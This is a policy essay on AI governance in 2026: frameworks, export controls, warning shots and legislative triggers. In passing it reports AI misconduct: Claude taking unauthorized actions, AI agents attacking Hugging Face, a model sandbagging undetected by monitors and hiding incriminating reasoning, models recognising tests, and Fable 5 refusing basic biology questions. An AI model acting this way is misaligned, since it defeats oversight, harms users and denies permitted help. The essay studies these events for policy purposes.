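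The attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and the Astra results as OpenAI's reasons for slowing down. The paper partly distinguishes their effects. The attack led OpenAI to stop some training for two weeks, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Astra results led to tighter conditions for work on that model. OpenAI held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

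Anthropic responded similarly to its own incidents. In *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Mills and Sabin note that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. In these cases, incidents did more to stop training, while test results mostly changed the conditions under which work continued.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring in its new safeguards added about 20% to the computing power that models used in the monitored work. The company probably wouldn't spend that much only to look responsible, but after July it also had to consider lawsuits and customers.

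### How the companies changed their frameworks

A company can change the rules it sets for itself. Anthropic made some of its revisions shortly before a rule would have become more demanding, according to its dated log (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the security standard it would soon have to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic called the change minor. Not all of the revisions loosened the policy. In March 2025, the company had added a threshold for help with weapons and split its threshold for automated AI research in two.

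The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. The new version relies more on published safety goals and regular reports estimating the risk from all of Anthropic's released models.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, acknowledges that many readers took Anthropic's old policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But the company had always kept the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was giving up its hard commitments and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments convincing.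 He still thought it better to drop a promise openly than to break it quietly later.

Part of the difficulty was that the tests were becoming harder to interpret. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A rule based on a threshold is hard to apply when the company cannot tell whether its model has crossed it. However, the rewrite's author had been pushing for it for about a year, so this result did not cause it.

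In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording tracked the danger better. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too.

Revising a rule when the evidence changes is sensible, and the ozone treaty worked partly because its members could do so. Those members made changes together, but an AI company can loosen its own rule alone. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company can also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If every company keeps this option, one careless developer's release could lead all the others to weaken their requirements.

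### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety, not to a specific incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company moved more than 100 technical staff from improving models' capabilities to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to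 improve safety*).

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued for slowing down partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. None of the reasons he gave was that a model had crossed a threshold, so a general trend seems to have moved him more than any single result. Since April, Anthropic's policy had stated explicitly that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it.

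The delay is some evidence that a company will act without a disaster of its own. That evidence is weakened by the five months of incidents across the industry that preceded the decision, some of them at Anthropic. The company had also completed a record share offering eleven days earlier, so it was under less pressure to raise money quickly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that one company's good practice spreads because job candidates, customers and reporters notice it and ask other companies to match it. This resembles the catalytic cooperation that Hale described in climate policy. Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting.

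Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

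### What moved the US government

In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview by giving it to organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix their own flaws first. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

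A company can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a licensing requirement. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the government cannot veto a launch and that a company does not have to wait the full 30 days.

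The order does not mention Mythos or any test result, so its text does not prove that either prompted it, but the indirect evidence is fairly strong. Bullock dates politicians' alarm to the announcement of Mythos in April, and the order followed within two months. The order defines a covered model only by its hacking ability, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported worrying results in biology a year earlier. The results probably explain why the order exists and what it covers better than they explain its date or its mildness. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting AI executives, and the evidence about hacking had presumably not changed much by the time the order was signed.

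Hacking results have several advantages as evidence. A software company can run an attack and see whether it works, whereas nobody can safely check whether a model's instructions would produce a dangerous virus. Government computers are among the likely targets, and much of the order concerns their defence. Intelligence agencies also have their own experts, who can check a result without relying on the company that reported it. Early access to a powerful hacking tool is useful to the government, so it gave up very little by adopting the remedy.

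The government took much stronger action on 12 June, ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had released Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June, and could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a link to Amazon's board, says that Amazon researchers prompted the action by using Fable 5 to learn how to conduct a cyberattack.

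Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards that blocked more requests. Some users then found that Fable 5 refused basic questions about biology.

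An informal demonstration by another company led to a stronger response than any formal evaluation had. Its content was apparently modest, but it concerned a product on sale, and officials already had a legal power they could use within days.

The agencies met the 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework required by the June order, but the White House had not published it by early September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown it to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 groups from the political left and right asked for the framework's release. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of hacking tests could help attackers or let companies train their models to pass. But when both the tests and the review rules are secret, legislators and other governments cannot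 use the results as evidence for a law or an agreement.

### How much proof to demand

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come before they are ready.

In a 2025 article in Science, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce more of it. For instance, governments could require companies to reveal more about their safety tests, and could protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

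Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that calls for evidence helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They also worry about who controls the evidence on AI, because AI companies hold much of it and can choose what to publish. Researchers find it easier to measure familiar harms than unprecedented ones, so requiring a high standard of proof makes action on new dangers less likely. Their paper lists 15 goals for rules that would reveal more evidence.

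The two papers recommend many of the same first steps, but they leave open the harder question of whether a government should restrict a model while the evidence is still incomplete. The answer should depend partly on how harmful a mistake would be. Early access for government testers takes a developer a few weeks at most, so a worrying score is probably enough to justify it. Withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people requires stronger evidence. If Anthropic described the June finding accurately, the directive was close to a regulatory false positive, though the company had an obvious interest in making the finding look small.

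### Models that recognise tests

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the evidence is likely to improve, but reassuring test results may be getting less reliable. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI pushed the model to evade the monitors in these tests, so they don't show how often it would do so otherwise.

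The problem affects reassuring results much more than alarming ones, because a model can hide its ability to break into a browser but cannot produce a working attack without that ability.

A reassuring test result can be hard to interpret, as one of OpenAI's own tests shows. The company gave its models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and planted decoy targets around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, as OpenAI concluded, but a model that had recognised the trap would also have avoided the decoys. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Companies can therefore trust results that indicate danger more than those that indicate safety, but their frameworks need both, because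 a company has to judge its safeguards sufficient before it releases a model.

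## Would a more harmful AI incident bring a stronger response?

The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and Congress passed no law in response. Many people who worry about AI expect governments to act only after a worse event, like Chernobyl or September 11. Some of them say that "regulation is written in blood". On this view, a grave incident is both necessary and sufficient for regulation, because politicians will not act before people die, and afterwards the danger will be too obvious to deny.

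The events of 2026 count against the first half of this view, at least for mild responses. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April alarmed officials even though it hurt nobody, and an executive order followed within two months. But most of the year's measures were voluntary or narrow, so a strong response may still require deaths.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during a campaign that used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The strike does not appear to have prompted any of the AI measures that governments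 adopted that autumn. This may be largely because it happened abroad and in wartime, but it shows that a link to AI and a large number of deaths are not always enough to bring a stronger response.

### The precedent of COVID-19

Soares (2022), an AI-risk researcher, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that even a grave AI incident would achieve little. He used the response to COVID-19 as a test case. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments were still nowhere near a global ban on "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more infectious or more deadly in order to study them. Soares reasoned that such a ban should be far easier to win than limits on AI. Governments often fund gain-of-function research themselves, and few people have a stake in it, whereas enormous commercial interests favour rapid AI development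 and the argument for expecting an AI catastrophe is more abstract.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody has established that laboratory research caused the pandemic. People who believed the virus came from an animal had less reason to see it as a warning about laboratories. The United States also paused funding for some of this research in 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, and lifted the pause in 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. Neither step was a global ban, but the 2014 pause followed accidents much smaller than a pandemic.

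One reader objected that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, such as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Another replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that COVID-19 should shock only someone who had assumed that governments act quickly and rationally. Soares considered whether sensible advisers might become more senior and so more influential, but answered that anyone who relies on this has to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

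Two of the replies to Soares fit the events of 2026 fairly well. One predicted that governments would use tools they already had, as the Commerce Department did in June when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. The other said that a warning shot could work by changing what AI companies do, and OpenAI did stop some training after the July attack. But events have supported Soares's pessimism about coordinated restraint between governments. The United States and China agreed only on a channel for handling incidents.

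### Leaders who fear for themselves

Some advocates of AI safety think pandemics are the wrong comparison. Politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting, because their own lives were not clearly at risk. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including them. These advocates argue that if leaders came to believe this, they would treat AI as seriously as a possible war and would act without needing a disaster first. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

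The nuclear case supports only part of this argument. Governments did act before the first explosion, but by trying to build the bomb. A leader who understands how powerful AI could become may similarly want to have it first. The two superpowers never agreed on the terms of disarmament, and they accepted a partial test ban only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them.

American policy in 2026 followed a similar course, since much of the order that followed Mythos was about defending government computers. But the argument also depends on leaders believing they are personally in danger, and in September Trump was still calling warnings about AI safety a "hoax".

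### Recognising a warning

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an event persuades only people who are prepared to interpret it. They must already know that such an event would confirm that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly when it happens, and see something they can do in response. For Elmore, the warning shot was ChatGPT. She had followed the debate over whether machines could master human language, so when ChatGPT did, she drew conclusions about how soon more dangerous AI would arrive and left her job in another field.

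She imagines how an unprepared public would interpret a real disaster. An AI system that runs intensive-care equipment decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and it kills several thousand of them in various ways. One hospital reports a power cut and another reports a faulty software update. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

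The July attack supports Elmore's theory in one respect. People disagreed about the attack largely according to what they already believed, just as state legislatures responded to mass shootings with the gun laws their majorities already favoured. But the confusion she expects over the cause did not occur, because OpenAI admitted responsibility within five days. Her theory is also hard to test after an event, because if nothing changes, the theory's supporters can always say that the public was not ready. A fairer test is to ask people beforehand what would change their minds.

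### What forecasters said would change their minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading and discussion among 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Over the eight weeks, the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the worried specialists.

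The researchers also asked how particular events before 2030 would change these estimates.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' estimate if it happens (if not) | Worried group's estimate if it happens (if not) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes one disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 0.25% (0.10%) | 32% (22%) |
| AI causes two disasters, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 1.3% (0.1%) | 17% (23%) |
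| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% (0.1%) | 25% (23%) |
| AI plays a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks, and a cyberattack kills or injures at least 100 people | 0.12% (0.10%) | 21% (21%) |

Two growing disasters would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk thirteenfold, but only to about one in 77. The sceptics also put the chance of such disasters at just 0.25%, compared with 5% for the worried group. The cyberattacks would barely change either group's estimate, which matters because the incidents of 2026 mostly involved hacking.

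The worried group's answer about two disasters depended on how long they spent on it. The disasters raised their median estimate to 37% in a ten-minute version of the question, but lowered it to 17% when they spent about an hour on it. One plausible reason is that people first think of how dangerous the AI must be, and only later of how society would react. But with eleven people in a group, the change could also be chance.

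According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The question about copying and avoiding shutdown reduced the expected disagreement more than almost any other, but closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. Most of that reduction came from the worried group expecting to be less worried if evaluators found nothing. The July attack does not settle the question, because breaking into a company's systems does not show that the agents could survive an attempt to shut them down.

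Both groups cared a lot about the opinions of people like themselves. The sceptics' median estimate would rise to 1% if superforecasters as a group became much more worried, and the worried group's would fall to 6% if most of a named list of alignment researchers halved their estimates. An incident may therefore persuade people partly by persuading those they trust, which would fit Elmore's emphasis on preparation.

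These figures measure beliefs about extinction, not support for a law. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". A disaster could therefore win support for regulation from people whose estimates hardly changed. Neither group thought that a federal rule requiring tests before release would affect the risk. The worried group gave such a rule an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 10%. In December 2026 federal testing was still voluntary.

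### A test case: an attack on infrastructure

A higher death toll is only one thing that might make an incident persuasive. People who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development have proposed eight criteria for judging whether an event would lead to real restraint. One is that a policy response is ready and has well-placed advocates, which hardly depends on the event. To see how the other seven apply, suppose that attackers use AI agents to cut off water and electricity in several American cities for a week.

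| Criterion | How the attack could meet it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Hackers have attacked infrastructure before, and agents reduce the skill required | Defenders may use AI to fix the flaws first |
| Timely | Existing models may be capable enough | The emergency may absorb governments while AI development continues |
| Visceral | Millions of people lose water and power | A shorter outage may make little impression |
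| Sudden | The taps run dry on the same day | Years of smaller attacks may have made people used to them |
| Unexpected | The scale, or the agents' skill, may surprise people | Experts and films have predicted such attacks for years |
| Attributed to AI | Computer records may show work too fast for a person | The public may blame poor security or a foreign government |
| Backlash | People may turn against AI development | Utilities and governments may buy more AI for defence |

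Past attacks show how much the response depends on an attack's effect on daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was technically impressive, but few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers across the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. Within three weeks the federal government had ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks.

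That response was quick and binding, but it focused on strengthening the victims' defences. An AI-assisted attack would probably bring a similar response. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that hackers had used Claude, it argued that the abilities they had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence. Governments largely accepted this reasoning in 2026, and Anthropic first gave Mythos to organisations that maintain critical infrastructure. For hacking alone, this may be the right policy, since an AI model that finds a flaw before criminals do prevents harm. But the policy does much less about a model that its developer cannot control, and it gives everyone another reason to want more capable models.

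An incident may also be difficult to attribute to AI. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and it was unclear from early accounts whether AI had been involved. If the attacker were a hostile state, the public would probably direct most of its anger at that state.

A deadlier attack would feel more visceral, but it would not be easier to trace. A pandemic started with a chatbot's help could kill far more people than a water supply failure. But scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and proving that AI had helped might require chat records that the company never kept. Governments would also want AI to help design vaccines. A more harmful incident could therefore weaken the response to AI even as it strengthened the response to the harm.

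### Responses that go wrong

A strong response can also be a bad one, and people who study AI risk have cited the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. Before September 2001, George W. Bush had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy, and those who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein were one faction among several in his administration. Iraq had no part in the September 11 attacks, but the attacks made that faction's general view that hostile states threatened America much more persuasive. Vice President Dick Cheney also feared that terrorists would next use biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded Iraq and found no stockpiles of such weapons.

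The analogy is partly encouraging for people who want strict AI rules. Officials considered larger attacks that had not happened, as well as another hijacking, and they led public opinion rather than waiting for it. An AI-assisted crime could similarly give more influence to people whose main worry is losing control of AI. But officials who get their way in a panic may choose the wrong target or carry out the policy badly, and the failure can discredit them. The Iraq war damaged many politicians who had supported it.

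The analogy fits executive action better than legislation, because a president can start a war far more easily than Congress can pass a law that a rich industry opposes. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within days of their release, on evidence that the company called minor.

An incident could also lead to an arms race. After Sputnik, Congress passed a large education programme in less than a year, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had about tripled. The July attack did not make the companies involved race, and some of them slowed down. An attack by China might start a race, since many American politicians already describe AI as a race against China.

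Another danger is that companies may keep incidents secret. OpenAI's quick admission made the cause of the July attack clear, but California later sued the company over it. Another company might decide it is safer to say nothing. So far, some companies have disclosed their own incidents promptly and others have not.

### The moral objection to hoping for a disaster

Some people who work on AI safety say openly that they hope for a warning shot. Elmore finds this callous because the purpose of the work is to prevent such disasters. Others object that this hope treats the public with contempt, because it assumes that people cannot understand a danger until it has killed some of them.

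A small disaster would certainly kill people, and nobody knows that it would help prevent a much larger one. That weakens the case for thinking a small disaster worth having, even for someone who judges actions only by their results. The worried forecasters' one-hour answers seem to support that case, because a fall of six percentage points in the risk of extinction would save far more lives in expectation than two disasters would take. But those answers described what the forecasters would believe in a world where the disasters had happened, which is not the same as the effect of the disasters themselves, and the ten-minute answers pointed the other way.

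Hoping for a disaster does not cause one, and preparing for one is sensible. The more serious temptation is to oppose a safety measure because it would prevent small accidents that might have served as warnings. That would let people come to harm in the hope of a political effect. The strike on Minab, for example, does not seem to have had that effect.

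## Can a response be fixed before the evidence arrives?

Before a danger appears, governments can pass a law that sets out the response and the evidence that will trigger it. The political argument then takes place while the costs are uncertain and nobody knows who will bear them, and the evidence can lead to action without another argument.

Suppose five AI companies each have a one-in-five chance of being the first to build a model that fails a safety test. A proposed rule would require that company to delay its model, which would cost it $1 billion. Having a rule that customers trust would be worth $300 million to each of the five. Before the tests, each company expects to gain $300 million and lose $200 million, so all five support the rule. Once a company fails, it stands to lose a net $700 million and will oppose the rule.

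By then, however, the rule is already law. The trigger means that the people who want to avoid action have to get a bill through the legislature, rather than the people who want it. This makes action more likely, because legislatures usually do nothing. The argument is weaker when one company is well ahead of the others, because that company can guess that it will be the first to fail and will oppose the rule from the start.

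### A food law, a budget law and fishing limits

In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that new food additives were safe. A clause named after Representative James Delaney added that no additive could count as safe if appropriate tests showed that it caused cancer in people or animals. Regulators could not weigh the dose or the additive's benefits.

In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, because a Canadian study had found bladder tumours in rats that ate large amounts of it. The agency had already banned cyclamate, so saccharin was the only artificial sweetener left on the American market, and diabetics, dieters and soft drink makers protested. By one widely repeated calculation, a person would have to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose. In November Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead, and kept renewing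 the suspension. Later research suggested that the tumours arose through a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Congress was probably right about saccharin, but the trigger had lasted only eight months once it affected something millions of people wanted.

The failure of a similar clause for food colourings shows that a rule requiring an agency to act still needs somebody to enforce it. In 1990 the FDA banned Red No. 3 in cosmetics because the dye had caused tumours in rats, but it did not revoke the dye's approval for food until January 2025, after campaigners had petitioned the agency.

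The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a limit on the US federal deficit that was to fall to zero by 1991. If forecasts put the deficit more than $10 billion above the year's limit, automatic cuts would make up the difference, half of them from defence. Social Security and several other programmes were exempt. In 1986 the Supreme Court barred the official responsible for the final calculation from making it, because Congress could remove him from office. Congress gave the job to the White House budget office in 1987 and postponed the zero limit to 1993.

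Because the law tested a forecast, officials could pass the test by assuming strong economic growth, and nothing happened if the actual deficit turned out larger. The 1990 deficit was about $221 billion, while the original limit for that year was $36 billion. By then the rule would have cut many programmes by roughly a third. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced it with caps on spending and a requirement to pay for new tax cuts and benefits. The replacement held for most of the 1990s, probably because it limited what Congress itself voted for, whereas a recession could push the deficit over a limit even if Congress had done nothing wrong.

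Fisheries have the best record of fixing a response in advance. A harvest control rule ties the permitted catch to the measured size of a fish stock. One rule used on the American Pacific coast reduces the catch when a stock falls below 40% of its unfished size and allows no catch below 10%. At 25%, boats may take half of what they could take at 40%. In 2021 Alaska closed its Bristol Bay red king crab fishery because the estimated number of mature females had fallen below 8.4 million, the minimum in the state's rule. The closure lasted two seasons and did not require a legislative vote.

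In *Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries* (2021), Michael Melnychuk and colleagues compared the management histories of 288 fish stocks around the world. Harvest control rules helped reduce overfishing and rebuild stocks, although formal recovery plans for depleted stocks made a larger difference. Places that adopt such rules often also have better surveys and enforcement, so the effect of the rule alone is uncertain. When ministers only receive advice on catch limits, they often exceed it. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found in *Landing the blame* (2016) that European Union ministers set about seven in ten catch limits above the scientific advice between 2001 and 2015, by an average of 20%.

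A harvest rule cannot correct a bad measurement. A 2008 assessment of cod in the Gulf of Maine was far too optimistic. A new assessment in 2011 revealed the mistake, and regulators cut the catch limit by more than three-quarters in 2013.

### Why the crab rule held

Alaska's rule relied on an estimate of the crab population, which is harder to adjust than an economic forecast. The government biologists who made the estimate did not stand to lose money if the fishery closed, whereas the White House budget office had its own budget to defend when it calculated the deficit.

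The action was also tolerable to most of the public. Closing a fishery is a disaster for its crews and some coastal towns, but other people can eat something else. Many harvest rules also reduce the catch in stages, so a complete closure is rare, whereas the Delaney clause allowed only a complete ban.

A trigger will not last unless somebody would lose from its repeal. Legislators could have rewritten any of these rules, so their legal status does not explain why some survived. Alaskan crab boats have held individual shares of the catch since 2005, and a share is worth little if the stock collapses, so part of the industry has a reason to defend the limit. Saccharin users saw no benefit in the ban, and no particular group profits from a smaller deficit. Three well-known cases can't prove that these conditions are necessary, but each failure is easy to trace to the lack of at least one.

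### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky proposed a general form for AI triggers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has a certain ability, its developer must delay it until certain safeguards are in place. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and protect the model from theft. Companies' frontier safety frameworks already took this if-then form.

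People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who thinks a dangerous ability is decades away gives up almost nothing by promising safeguards for it. But a company can rewrite a promise it made to itself, as several have done, unless a law prevents it.

### Laws that require incident reports

The AI triggers already in law mostly require a company to report what happened. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

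California's law, SB 53, covers harm from tampering with a model, loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and that the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

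New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). To get the law passed, legislators gave up mandatory outside audits and accepted lower fines (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

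These duties demand little of companies, as the duty to warn neighbouring countries after Chernobyl demanded little of governments, and their main benefit is the evidence they produce. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, because large developers must give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in such use.

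However, much of this evidence will not be public. The bill's text, as posted by the law firm Sidley, lets companies submit the summaries confidentially and exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals. Starting the reporting deadline at discovery is also a problem, because a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. Anthropic found its own break-ins by reviewing past test runs, which a less careful company might not have done.

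### The bills of December 2026

Three bills before Congress would go further by letting the government stop a model. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models.

| Bill | Who would test | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | A release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
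| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any release that it has not approved |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The outline includes fines and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). They released a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, the government would test models before a company used them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

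The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its first warning about the model. The other two bills depend on a regulator that does not exist yet, so their testing could hardly start immediately either.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan in July, partly to avoid having different rules in each state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

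These bills are only partly triggers. The SAFE AI Act allows officials to block a model but doesn't require them to, so an official who finds a model dangerous may still let it through, perhaps after the company contacts them. The MONITOR Act's licences come closer to a trigger, because a model can't be released until somebody approves it, so it stays unreleased if officials are deadlocked.

Anthropic has privately offered Congress a draft bill with a more exact test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Unlike the 8.4 million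 crabs, the damage would have to be forecast, and the deficit law showed how much leeway a forecast leaves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator hoping for next year's contract could still have a reason to be lenient. In September twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* reports that who should run the tests was also a main dispute in the Senate talks that later stalled (Stan (2026)).

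Government testers do not depend on companies for business, but they can face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If a president wanted a model released or a company punished, those testers would be in a difficult position.

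### Other things to prepare

A country that cannot agree on a trigger can still shorten the time between evidence and action by having a bill ready. This helped after the drug scandals of 1937 and 1962, and the three bills from December could serve the same purpose if they fail at first.

A standing investigator would help with attribution. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents but cannot write safety rules. Congress made it independent of the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it could criticise the department. AI has no equivalent body. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but as a nonprofit it cannot compel companies to hand over records.

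The action also has to be technically possible when it is needed. The AI Kill Switch Act would help by requiring developers to be able to slow down or suspend a system as well as shut it off (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)).

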